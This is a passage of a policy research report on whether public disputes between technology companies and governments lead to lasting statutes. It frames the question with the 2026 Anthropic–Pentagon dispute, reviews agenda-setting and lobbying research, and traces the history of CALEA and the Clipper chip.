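# Do public standoffs between technology companies and governments produce lasting legislation?

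## What counts as a standoff and as a lasting law

Since the early 1990s, technology companies and governments have quarrelled in public over encryption, access to customers' data and surveillance. Some of these quarrels came shortly before a new law. Others ended in court or with a contract, or faded. Even when a law followed, it is often hard to tell whether the quarrel had much to do with it.

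Public standoffs with governments now involve AI companies too. On 26 February 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, publicly turned down a demand from the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei kept two exceptions: mass surveillance inside the United States, and weapons that pick and attack targets with no human involved. He wrote that if such surveillance is legal today, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI.

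Members of Congress reacted at once. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) quotes Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, saying that Congress "needs to weigh in", and the Democrat Elissa Slotkin blaming Congress itself for setting no limits on AI in weapons. A few days later Ron Wyden, another Democrat, promised to seek bipartisan support for a bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate's Wyden Pledges Battle Over Pentagon Ban on Anthropic* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff promised a bill "in the coming weeks" in a release from his office (2026).

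Judging by the overall rate, promises like these usually fail, since about one in sixty of the bills introduced in Congress becomes law. But that rate includes a great many bills whose sponsors never expected a vote, and a bill that comes out of a famous dispute might do better. Finding out requires fixed definitions of a standoff and a lasting law.

A **standoff** is a dispute in which a company openly refuses, contests or sues over a government demand about its technology. Lobbying privately against a bill does not count, and neither does handing over data while complaining about the demand.

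A **statute** is a law that a legislature passes. A **binding rule** is any legal duty or ban that courts or Congress can enforce, whether or not it is in a statute. A **lasting statute** is one whose main duty is still in force five years after enactment. Five years is somewhat arbitrary, but any American law that lasts that long has survived at least one presidential election and two congressional ones. Younger laws are marked "too early to say". The five-year test is also easy to pass, since a law that nobody obeys can meet it, and so can one that expires in its sixth year.

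### Where else a dispute can end

A court can rule on whether the government may make its demand. The ruling counts as a binding rule because it binds both sides and, if it comes from an appeals court, the lower courts under it. But judges decide only the case in front of them, and if either side gives up first, there is usually no ruling. Where a ruling interprets a statute, Congress can override it by amending the statute.

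An agency can also issue a binding regulation under powers that an earlier statute gave it. The agency can repeal the regulation later, normally after publishing the proposed repeal and taking comments. Congress can strike down a recent regulation by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

A contract binds only the parties who signed it, and only while it runs. Anthropic's two limits were in its contract terms and in safeguards built into Claude, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). This arrangement is weak because the customer can go elsewhere. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, made this point to Axios during the dispute, saying that if Anthropic would not go along, "there are other sources".

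A company's own policy is weaker still, because the company can rewrite it at any time. The weakest outcome is quiet withdrawal, in which the government drops its demand or the company drops the customer. Nobody's legal position changes, so the next official can make the same demand.

Executive directives deserve separate treatment because they are easy to mistake for law. The Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is numbered and published, and the department's staff have to follow it. But the department wrote it and can change or waive it without anyone else's approval. During the talks, Anthropic feared that a future administration could revoke the Pentagon's guidelines on surveillance, according to a report on the website of WCBM, a Baltimore radio station. An administration could not revoke a statute on its own, because repealing a statute takes another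 statute.

### How a bill becomes law, and why few do

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes how a bill reaches the full House or Senate. A member introduces the bill in one chamber, which sends it to the committee that handles the subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, so the chair chooses which ones to take up. Committee members vote on changes to a chosen bill at a meeting called a markup, and a majority can then send it to the full chamber.

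Many bills stop there too. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide what comes to a vote. They bring up most bills under a fast procedure that allows no amendments and requires two-thirds of those voting. In the Senate, ending debate on most questions takes three-fifths of the members, usually 60 votes, so a minority can block a vote (the filibuster). Both chambers must then agree on identical text. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If the process isn't finished within the two-year Congress in which the bill was introduced, the sponsor has to start again.

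Members of Congress introduced 10,617 bills and joint resolutions, the two kinds of measure that can become law, in 2023 and another 5,937 in 2024, according to the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024, 2026). Committees sent fewer than one in ten of the bills to the floor. President Biden vetoed 13 measures in those two years, 11 of them resolutions to strike down agency regulations, and Congress overrode none.

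The 118th Congress produced 274 laws, 34 in its first session and 240 in its second, according to the National Archives' *118th Congress* lists. That is 1.7% of what members introduced. In the 1950s, Congress passed an average of around 828 bills every two years, according to Brookings Institution data in Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024).

The laws that pass are often minor. Axios' *Capitol Hill stunner* (2023) found that the vast majority of 2023's laws were uncontroversial, including several that renamed clinics for veterans and one that ordered a commemorative coin for the Marine Corps. The other main group of laws raised the debt ceiling or kept the government funded.

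The one-in-sixty figure somewhat understates how often proposals become law. Sponsors often introduce the same text in both chambers, so one proposal counts as two bills. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-made ones, began as H.R. 633 and S. 146. More importantly, a bill that fails on its own can still pass as a few pages of a larger one.

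Even with those allowances, AI bills have done badly. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected AI bills, listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted. In mid-September, consensus was still "elusive" and President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Because Congress rarely overrides a veto, a president's opposition matters a lot long before a bill reaches the White House.

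The time of year also matters. By Roll Call's count, the 118th Congress had enacted only 106 laws by 23 October 2024, so more than half of its eventual 274 came in roughly its last ten weeks. A promise made in March could therefore still be kept even if it has produced nothing by September.

**Must-pass bills** are the main way around these obstacles. A must-pass bill is one that Congress passes nearly every year, such as the spending laws or the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy. Members attach other proposals to these bills because failing to pass them would have serious consequences. Senate rules make this easier because most amendments there do not have to concern the subject of the bill. The text of the NDAA for 2027 on the House Rules Committee's site in December 2026 also contains a water projects act, a forestry act, and the yearly acts for the State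 Department and the intelligence agencies. Slotkin introduced a bill on military AI in March 2026 and told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that she expected its contents to go into that year's NDAA.

This route has drawbacks. A few leaders settle the final text, and they can drop a provision if nobody will hold up the whole bill to keep it. Some provisions restrict only how the department spends one year's money, so they expire with that year and fall well short of a lasting statute.

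A **sunset** is a date on which a law or power expires unless Congress renews it. Most laws are hard to repeal because a repeal bill has to get past the same committees and the same 60 votes as any new bill. Those obstacles make a law with a sunset harder to keep, because renewing it also takes a new bill. Still, Congress moves fast when it faces a deadline like this. In April 2024, Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants, was about to lapse. The renewal bill went from introduction to signature in eleven days, according to the dates in the Congressional Record. On 30 September 2023, hours before government funding ran out, a stopgap spending bill was introduced, passed and signed in a single day.

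A sunset also gives critics a regular chance to ask for changes. The Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise defence contracts, was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Pentagon officials had talked of using it against Anthropic. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district is in Silicon Valley, planned to amend it during its renewal to bar agencies from retaliating against AI suppliers, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026).

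### Four questions for every dispute

1. Did a statute follow?
2. On whose terms: the government's, the company's, or a compromise?
3. Did it last five years?
4. Did the public dispute cause it?

A dispute that ended in a ruling or a regulation does not count as producing a statute, even if the company won everything it asked for. Rulings and regulations can be real gains, but they are not legislation.

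Judging a law's terms means comparing its final text with what each side publicly demanded beforehand. "The government" means whichever part of the state made the demand, usually an agency or a ministry, and legislators may side against it. In February 2026, according to Axios, the senior Republicans and Democrats on the Senate's defence committees wrote privately to the Pentagon and Anthropic, asking them to settle and the Pentagon to extend its deadline, but the Pentagon did not extend it.

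Causation is the hardest criterion to establish. A law passed after a standoff may not have resulted from it, and we can't observe what would have happened without the standoff. Three checks help determine whether the standoff caused the law.

If a bill was already drafted before a dispute, the dispute cannot have supplied the idea, though it may have sped the bill up. The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced on 17 March 2026, would among other things ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026). Senator Ed Markey and members of the House from both parties had already sought such a ban in 2023, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. Anthropic's refusal therefore did not inspire that provision.

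*Did lawmakers cite the dispute?* Hearings, press releases and floor speeches usually settle this. Citation alone is fairly weak evidence that the dispute influenced a law, because politicians like to tie their bills to whatever is in the news. Silence is stronger evidence that it didn't, since sponsors who never mention a dispute that filled the newspapers a few months earlier were probably not much influenced by it.

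*Does the text settle the disputed point?* A law can follow a standoff, and its sponsors can talk about the standoff constantly, without settling what the two sides fought over. Liccardo's amendment, for example, would have protected suppliers from punishment but did not address whether the military may use AI for domestic surveillance or for weapons that fire on their own.

A new bill that settles the disputed point, and that its sponsors link to the dispute, is good evidence that the dispute mattered. An old bill that sat in committee for years and then passed within months of the dispute is evidence that the dispute changed the timing. If a bill addresses a different issue, the dispute probably contributed little to it, even if the bill passed soon afterward. Political scientists have studied the same problem for decades in their work on how issues reach the agenda, and their theories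 give some reasons to expect each pattern.

### Which disputes get counted

The following chapters compare disputes ranging from the one over the US government's 1993 plan for a phone-encryption chip whose spare keys officials would hold, through similar fights in Britain and Australia, to one involving Anthropic. In each, a named company or group of companies openly opposed a government, and the public record is full enough to answer the four questions.

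Choosing well-documented disputes introduces a bias, because these are mostly famous ones, and a dispute may be famous partly because it led to a law or a big court case. Disputes that faded after a week of headlines are easier to miss. Standoffs on the list therefore probably led to a statute more often than standoffs in general, and there are too few cases per decade to treat the share that did as a meaningful percentage. The cases are better evidence of how disputes turn into laws than of how often they do.

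Leaving out secret disputes also biases any list of standoffs, but the direction of the bias is unclear. American law allows the government to forbid a company to reveal certain demands for data, sometimes for years, and talks over classified contracts are secret by default. Some companies must have refused in private and won, while others must have refused and then given in. Tillis, who was annoyed that the Anthropic dispute had become public, asked Axios why it was not "occurring in a boardroom". Presumably many disputes do occur there, and no list will include them unless somebody leaks or sues.

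## What research says about public conflict and new laws

Senator Tillis wished the Anthropic dispute had stayed in a boardroom. Political scientists have been writing since the 1950s about why some disputes become public and what happens to them afterward. Hardly any of this work is about technology companies, but it includes fairly definite claims about what a company gains and loses by going public.

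### How disputes become public, and for how long

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider observed that the result of a fight often depends on whether bystanders join in. He set out the idea in a 1957 article, *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, and developed it into a theory of politics in his book *The Semisovereign People* (1960). The side that is winning a private dispute wants to keep it private, while the losing side has a reason to bring in outsiders, because new participants might change the outcome. *E. E. Schattschneider*, an Oxford handbook entry on the book, describes this as a struggle between the "privatization" and "socialization" of issues.

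If Schattschneider is right, a company goes public when it expects to lose in private, for instance because the government can cancel its contract. Public standoffs would then be an unrepresentative set of disputes, mostly ones that were already going badly for the company. Outsiders who join the dispute also have their own aims, so a senator who takes up the company's cause may want a different law from the one the company wants.

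The economist Anthony Downs thought the public does not stay interested in a problem for very long. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described a cycle of five stages. At first, only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who also believe the problem can be fixed quickly. In the third stage, people gradually learn what a fix would cost and who benefits from the present arrangement. They then get discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. In the last stage, the issue remains in what Downs called a "twilight realm", with occasional revivals of interest.

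According to Downs, only some problems go through the cycle. They hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, they come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and they aren't exciting in themselves. Government surveillance fits this description fairly well, since few people ever find out that an agency read their messages, and many voters presumably think the agency keeps them safe.

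A company that takes a dispute public therefore has limited time, though Downs did not say how long. But he thought that whatever the government creates at the peak of attention almost always persists. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the 1960s War on Poverty and still existed in 1972. However, President Nixon began dismantling the agency the next year, and Congress abolished its successor in 1981. Some of its programmes survived in other departments, including Head Start, which serves preschool children.

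### Ready-made bills, new venues and sudden events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon tried to explain why Congress takes up an idea after years of ignoring it. He interviewed people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport. The book built on an older "garbage can" model of how organisations decide, in which problems, solutions, participants and decision opportunities often exist independently and combine unpredictably (Brookings, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026).

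Kingdon described three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists write proposals and argue about them, often for years before anyone else cares. The politics stream includes elections, the national mood and the priorities of whoever is in office. Sometimes a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics come together for a short period, called a **policy window**. "Policy entrepreneurs", who may be lawmakers, officials or lobbyists, try to push their proposals through before it closes.

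On this account, a standoff can supply a problem and perhaps some of the political conditions for a law, but not a bill, because good drafting takes too long. We should expect a law passed soon after a dispute to come from a draft that a committee or an advocacy group already had, and we should expect no law if there was no such draft. The draft may also come from the company's opponents, since police and intelligence agencies write proposals too and can use an opportunity that a company created.

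Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), explain why policy stays much the same for long periods and then changes sharply. Lawmakers can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave the rest to specialists, who mostly agree on how to think about their subject and change little. Occasionally the specialists lose control, often because outsiders have begun to see the issue differently, and policy changes sharply. This pattern is called "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* emphasises that the same institutions produce both the small adjustments and the sharp changes. A decade of little change is therefore a poor guide to what will happen the following year.

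The theory also covers where people take their disputes. A **venue** is an institution that decides an issue, such as a court, an agency, a committee or a state legislature, and people who are losing in one venue tend to try another. In a later volume, Baumgartner and Jones gave two examples. States moved first on welfare reform, and most of the action on tobacco came from legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted. Others copied these ideas until they became national policy. A company that is losing to an agency is likewise likely to look for another venue. Courts are the easiest to reach, because a company can sue on its own but needs several hundred legislators to pass a bill. This is a reason to expect standoffs to end in rulings more often than in statutes.

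Researchers at Penn State and Colorado State studied federal budgets and public laws from 1948 to 2020. As the parties became more polarized, Congress passed fewer bills, but those it passed were larger and changed policy more, according to Penn State's *Political polarization may slow legislation, make higher-stakes laws likelier*. This is consistent with Congress doing much of its work through a few huge must-pass bills.

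Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about **focusing events**, which are sudden, visible and usually harmful events that draw attention to a problem and can end a quiet period. Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect depends heavily on whether an organised group is ready to use it. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

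A standoff is a rather weak focusing event. It is sudden and visible, but it usually has no victims, and the harm the company warns about is in the future. A terrorist attack has victims and makes people ask which messages the police couldn't read, so the most powerful focusing events in this area may well work against the company.

### How often policy actually changes

None of these theories includes the odds that a conflict will change policy. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) has the best evidence on those odds. Earlier research had relied on famous cases and on bills that reached a vote, which makes lobbying look more effective than it is, so the five political scientists wanted a random sample of everything lobbyists work on.

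No list exists of the issues lobbyists work on, so the researchers sampled organisations from the disclosure reports that lobbying organisations must file by law. Organisations that filed more reports were more likely to be selected. The researchers asked an in-house lobbyist at each one for the most recent federal issue they had dealt with, however minor. This produced 98 issues, ranging from permanent trade relations with China to the rates that Medicaid pays social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

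Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and on 58 after four years. Where it had changed by then, the change was usually significant (27 issues) rather than modest (13 issues).

The success rate of 40 in 98 issues is far higher than the one bill in sixty that becomes law, but the two figures measure different things. Several bills can deal with one issue, and policy can also change through a regulation or an executive order. PPI, a Washington think tank, noted that a study longer than four years might have found a success rate above half. Lobbyists work on a longer timescale than that. On 62 of the issues, lobbying started before the study began and continued after its first two years, so a dispute that dominates the news for a month is often a small part of the whole effort.

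Attention from the media and the government was only weakly related to change. The researchers measured how much attention each issue received, and the correlation between that attention and change after four years was 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Attention to the issue | Issues | No change after four years | Modest change | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
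| Low | 29 | 20 | 2 | 7 |
| Moderate | 35 | 23 | 6 | 6 |
| High | 27 | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Very high | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The counts suggest a stronger relationship than the correlation does. Policy changed on 19 of the 34 issues in the bottom two rows and on 21 of the 64 in the top two. However, splitting the table there after seeing the numbers exaggerates the difference, and the study's test found no significant relationship. The expected change may also cause the coverage, because reporters cover issues that are about to move. Three of the four most prominent issues that changed were major initiatives of the president, which would have been news anyway. Publicity seems to help somewhat, but policy did not change on many famous issues.

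Money predicted the result even less well. Baumgartner and colleagues combined ten measures of each side's resources, including lobbying expenditure, campaign contributions and number of members, and found a correlation with success of 0.08. The main reason is that rich groups attract rich opponents, so one side had far more resources than the other on only 19 of the 98 issues. Where defenders of existing policy had the big advantage, they prevented change on six of seven issues. Where challengers had it, they got change on five of twelve, almost exactly the overall rate. In their statistical model, better-funded challengers were more likely to succeed within two years (32% against 17%), but the advantage had disappeared by the fourth year.

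The White House mattered much more. In the model, challengers had a 24% chance of some change within two years if the administration was not defending existing policy, and a 6% chance if it was. Defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it if the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance if it was. These estimates come from few cases. The administration defended existing policy on 18 issues, and significant change came on one of them within two years and on three within four years. But the difference is very large, much larger than for any other factor in the study.

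This matters for standoffs because the company's opponent is usually part of the executive branch. A company that refuses a demand no law backs is defending the status quo, so it wins if Congress does nothing. But a company that wants Congress to forbid the demand needs a new law over the administration's objections, which is about the worst position in the study.

Baumgartner and colleagues give several reasons why existing policy is hard to change. The first obstacle is often getting attention, a problem for more than 40% of the sides they studied. Defenders of existing policy need only raise doubts about a proposal's costs and side effects. Members of the other party may not object to a proposal but still prefer to spend their time on their own priorities. Committee chairs often helped write the policy they are now asked to replace. Perhaps most important, the specialists on each subject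 share most of the relevant facts, so a new argument rarely surprises them. When change does come, it tends to come all at once, because lawmakers and lobbyists watch each other and join efforts that seem to be gaining support.

### Who controls the text

A law can pass without being the one a company wanted. "Business Power and Democratic Politics", the closing chapter of Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), sums up the book's argument as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares. The book studies the rules on buying and selling companies in Europe and Japan. Voters mostly ignore these rules, so politicians defer to managers, who understand the subject and often sit on the committees that write the rules.

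*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, gives the example of the accounting firms involved in the collapse of Enron, an American energy company, in 2001. Once voters cared about auditors' conflicts of interest, parties and legislative committees did too, and business reporters found it worthwhile to learn the details. Then the firms' usual methods stopped working.

Ten years after the book, Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, found that backroom deals were still thriving, but that business had become less united. Individual companies, above all the technology giants, were replacing trade associations as the main political actors, which gives governments a chance to play companies off against one another. Culpepper cites Scott James's research on British banks after the financial crisis, which found that once it was clear the government would impose harsh structural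 reforms, each big bank stopped defending the industry and pursued its own interests.

A company that goes public is therefore likely to lose much of its control over any law that follows, and its competitors may make their own arrangements with the government. I think this is the most useful warning in the literature for a company considering a standoff, but it doesn't apply perfectly. In Culpepper's cases, managers want something that the public would dislike if it were paying attention. In a dispute over surveillance, the agency may be the one that benefits from private negotiations and deference to experts, so public attention could hurt the agency instead. Culpepper also argues that groups with less money can win on issues where they attract press coverage. The outcome therefore depends a lot on whether voters agree with the company, and they may not if the customer it is protecting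 is a suspected terrorist.

### Which laws last

Many of the 2,059 federal programmes that began between 1971 and 2003 did not survive intact, according to a 2010 article by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who were testing the old saying that government programmes are immortal. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, which rose further when control of Congress switched parties. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik put a programme's chance of ending or changing into something else at 4 to 5% a year for its first ten years.

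At that rate, between 77% and 82% of programmes would last five years intact. Most laws should therefore pass the five-year test for a lasting statute, whatever caused them. Laws that restrict surveillance might do better still because, unlike programmes, bans don't need money every year.

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compares reforms that lasted with ones that did not. It argues that a reform lasts if it changes the politics around it, so that people invest in the new arrangement and the old coalition cannot easily regroup. Airline deregulation did this, but the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed many special tax breaks, did not, and later Congresses brought tax breaks back. By the same logic, a privacy law should be safer once companies have built products and compliance departments around it.

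Political conditions at the time of passage also matter, but scholars disagree on how. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined why Congress amends some significant laws soon after passing them and leaves others alone. They found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws made by strong, unified ones. Divided government and ideological disagreement between the House and the Senate made amendment more likely. Later political conditions and court decisions also affected whether Congress amended a law.

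An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued the reverse, that a reform passed under divided government needs support from both parties, which should protect it when the majority changes. Maltzman and Shipan have the stronger evidence, since the Cato essay relies on a few examples. But the two claims may be compatible, because Congress can amend a bipartisan law repeatedly without repealing it. Under this report's definition, a law that Congress has amended five times is still lasting if its main duty survives.

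Two workplace-safety measures in the lobbying study suggest that broad agreement protects a rule. Congress passed a law to reduce needle injuries in hospitals with no opposing votes, and nobody tried to repeal it. By contrast, the Clinton administration issued sweeping rules on physical strain at work after the November 2000 election, despite furious opposition from business. The new Congress revoked them shortly after President Bush took office.

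These comparisons make it hard to tell how much difference passing a policy made, because popular policies are more likely both to pass and to last. *How long do policy changes matter* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) gets around this by comparing state policies that voters narrowly approved in referendums with ones they narrowly rejected, using more than 800 policies since 1900. Which side wins a vote that close is largely luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the approved policies were in place, against just under 40% of the rejected ones, many of which had passed at a later attempt.

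Freitas-Groff argues that policies last because people stop thinking about them once the vote is over. Policies that had more news coverage beforehand, or that directly affected more people, lasted somewhat less well, so laws that come out of a loud public dispute may be slightly less durable. The smaller dataset on Congress shows similar persistence, but failed proposals there often passed later in a weaker form. A standoff that seems to have produced a law may therefore only have produced a stronger or earlier version of it.

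### Weak points in the evidence

Nearly all of these numbers come from the United States, and most concern domestic subjects such as health care, taxes and trade. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably undercounts issues that only courts or agencies deal with, and standoffs spend a lot of time before both. The data are also more than twenty years old. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, revisits the 98 issues to check whether the original winners are still the winners.

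A more basic difficulty is that policies in the lobbying study stayed stable partly because everyone who worked on an issue knew roughly the same facts. In a national security dispute, such as one over classified surveillance, the government knows much more than the company, and the company knows more than the public. A single leak could therefore change opinion far more than another study of petrol standards would.

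The problem with Kingdon's account is that it is hard to refute. If a law passes, a scholar can nearly always find a policy window that opened, and if it doesn't, the scholar can say the window was shut. Researchers published more than 600 articles applying the framework between 2000 and 2022, but that number is weak evidence for it. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, found that most applications engage only superficially with wider theories of policymaking. The best way to make the theory testable is to say in advance what would count against it. The date of a law's first draft is a good test because anyone can look it up.

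### Five predictions

1. **Most standoffs will not lead to a statute that settles the disputed point.** The 58 unchanged issues out of 98 are the best guide, although famous disputes may do a little better. Companies should get rulings more often than statutes.

2. **When a statute does follow, most of its text will be older than the dispute.** A major law that somebody wrote from scratch after a standoff, and that passed quickly, would count against Kingdon.

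3. **The president's position will matter more than the company's money or its press coverage.** Limits on an agency should pass mainly when the administration accepts them. The clearest counterexample would be a statute that restricts an agency and that Congress passed over the administration's open opposition.

4. **Going public will cost the company control over the text.** The final law should follow the wishes of legislators and agencies more closely than the company's. If companies regularly get the wording they asked for, Culpepper's rule does not extend to standoffs.

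5. **Laws that pass will usually still be in force five years later, though often with amendments.** Roughly four in five should survive, if federal programmes are a fair comparison. Failures should be more common when control of Congress has changed hands since the law passed.

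## Phone wiretaps and the Clipper chip, 1992–2000

In the early 1990s, American officials feared that new technology would soon make wiretaps useless. Digital exchanges and mobile phones made it harder to pick one suspect's calls out of a network. Cheap encryption, which scrambles a message so that only somebody with the key can read it, could hide what a suspect said even if the police intercepted the call. The FBI asked Congress to deal with the network problem, and Congress passed a law in 1994. The White House tried to deal with encryption without Congress, using a chip with a spare key for the government and limits on what companies could export. By 2000 it had abandoned the chip and lifted most of the export limits, and Congress had passed no law on either.

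### The FBI's 1992 proposal

Phone companies had resisted wiretaps before. Shortly after Congress authorised court-ordered taps in 1968, one company refused to provide lines for the FBI, and in 1970 an appeals court ruled that the law did not oblige it to help. The ruling led Congress to change the law in the government's favour two months later, "with little debate", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994). That change is still in force.

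That statute made companies help with individual taps but did not make them build networks that the police could tap. The FBI (1992) drafted a bill to require this, and by September the first Bush administration was promoting a revised version. It covered every provider of electronic communications and every owner of a private switchboard. Within three years, they would have to let the police intercept any user's messages in real time, without the user noticing. The penalty for not complying was $10,000 a day, though the Attorney General could grant exemptions.

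Thirty-five companies and groups signed an analysis urging Congress to reject the bill. They included AT&T, IBM, Microsoft, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Senator Patrick Leahy put their analysis into the Congressional Record (*Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal*, 1992).

The signatories' main complaint was the bill's scope. It reached email systems, online services, office computer networks and possibly cash machines, so almost every business in the country would have had to worry about it. They also doubted that the bill was needed. Courts had authorised 856 wiretaps on the content of communications in 1991, about one for every 160,000 phone lines, and the signatories knew of no tap that had failed because of the equipment's design. They warned that mandatory "back doors" could "become known to and be exploited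 by criminals", and that foreign customers might avoid American products.

The FBI replied that it was only preserving the status quo, by which it meant what the police could do in practice, which was shrinking. For the signatories, the status quo was what the law required of companies, which the bill would have greatly expanded. But they accepted that the FBI was entitled to full cooperation with lawful taps, so there was room for a deal. Leahy, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible, told the Senate that it was too late in the session to settle the issue and promised to work on it over the following months.

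### What each side got in 1994

The FBI came back in March 1994 under a new director, Louis Freeh, with 91 cases in which technology had obstructed a tap. When people questioned the evidence, it collected more and reported 183 cases. In the largest group, 54 cases, mobile networks could not handle enough taps at once. In another 33, the police could not capture the digits a suspect dialled while they listened to the call. In 30 more, the obstacle was a feature such as speed dialling, call waiting or call forwarding. Congress's auditors agreed that the problem was real. The FBI gave the committees the details on condition that they stayed private, so outsiders could not check them. But by August even Roy Neel, the phone industry's chief spokesman, conceded that the police would probably lose access to some new services.

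The bill Leahy and his House counterparts negotiated became the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). It gave a large role to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates phone companies.

| | FBI's 1992 proposal | CALEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All providers of electronic communications, and owners of private switchboards | Phone carriers, but not "information services" such as email, online services and internet providers |
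| Who pays | Companies, and so their customers | The government for older equipment, with $500 million authorised; carriers for most new equipment |
| Technical details | Broad duties in the statute, with exemptions from the Attorney General | Industry bodies write the standards, and anyone can appeal to the FCC |
| Services the police can't tap | Banned in early drafts | Allowed if making them tappable is not reasonably achievable |

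The law required a carrier employee, not the police, to switch on any tap inside the carrier's exchange. It also required a court order, rather than a subpoena, for records of whom a person had emailed.

The encryption clause has mattered most since then. According to the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, a carrier "shall not be responsible for decrypting, or ensuring the government's ability to decrypt" what a customer has encrypted, unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to decrypt it. A carrier can therefore sell encryption that it cannot break, and the House Judiciary Committee wrote that nothing in the clause prohibits this.

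The House subcommittee and the full committee approved the bill by voice vote, and President Clinton signed it on 25 October 1994, two weeks before the midterm elections. The administration wanted the law and the bill's opponents had got most of what they asked for, so supporters did not have to override a veto or break a filibuster.

### Missed deadlines

CALEA gave carriers until October 1998 to comply, and most were far from ready. The industry and the FBI could not agree on what carriers had to provide. By March 1997 the technical standard was 16 months late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. Equipment makers adopted a standard that December over the FBI's objections, and the FBI asked the FCC to add a "punch list" of features missing from it. One would let the police keep listening to the other people on a conference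 call after the suspect put them on hold. Privacy groups thought the standard already went too far, because it gave the police the location of the nearest mobile mast.

By March 1998, carriers had not modified any equipment under the law and the FBI had paid them nothing, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006). The FCC extended everyone's deadline to June 2000, and in August 1999 it ordered carriers to add six of the punch-list features. An appeals court threw out four of the six because the FCC had not explained its reasoning, and in 2002 the FCC put them back with a fuller explanation. Meanwhile, it granted further extensions in batches, one to about a thousand carriers. The FCC estimated from confidential industry figures that the standard and the six features would bring equipment makers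 about $1.25 billion, two and a half times what Congress had authorised.

By 2006 the FBI had spent more than $450 million, and it estimated that only 10 to 20% of landline switches complied, compared with about 90% of newer mobile switches. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had never taken a carrier to court for noncompliance. FBI officials said they could not, because older equipment counted as compliant until the government paid to upgrade it and the FCC had extended the deadline for newer equipment. Both protections came from the 1994 bargain. The landline delays probably did little harm to investigations, since 88% of the wiretaps that courts authorised in 2004 were on portable devices.

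CALEA passes the five-year test because its main duty is still in force 32 years after enactment. But at the five-year mark, the FCC was still excusing every carrier from that duty.

### Broadband and Salt Typhoon

The FCC later narrowed the exemption for information services. CALEA let it treat a company as a phone carrier if the company's service replaced "a substantial portion" of local phone service. In 2004 law enforcement agencies asked the FCC to apply this power to the internet, and in August 2005 it extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. The House Judiciary Committee had named internet service providers among the exempt companies in 1994, so opponents had a reasonable argument that Congress never intended this. A split appeals court upheld the FCC on 9 June 2006, according to K&L Gates' *D.C. Circuit Upholds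 Extension of CALEA to VoIP and Broadband Providers*. The government thus regained part of what it had conceded, and it did so without asking Congress for a new law. Email and most messaging software stayed exempt.

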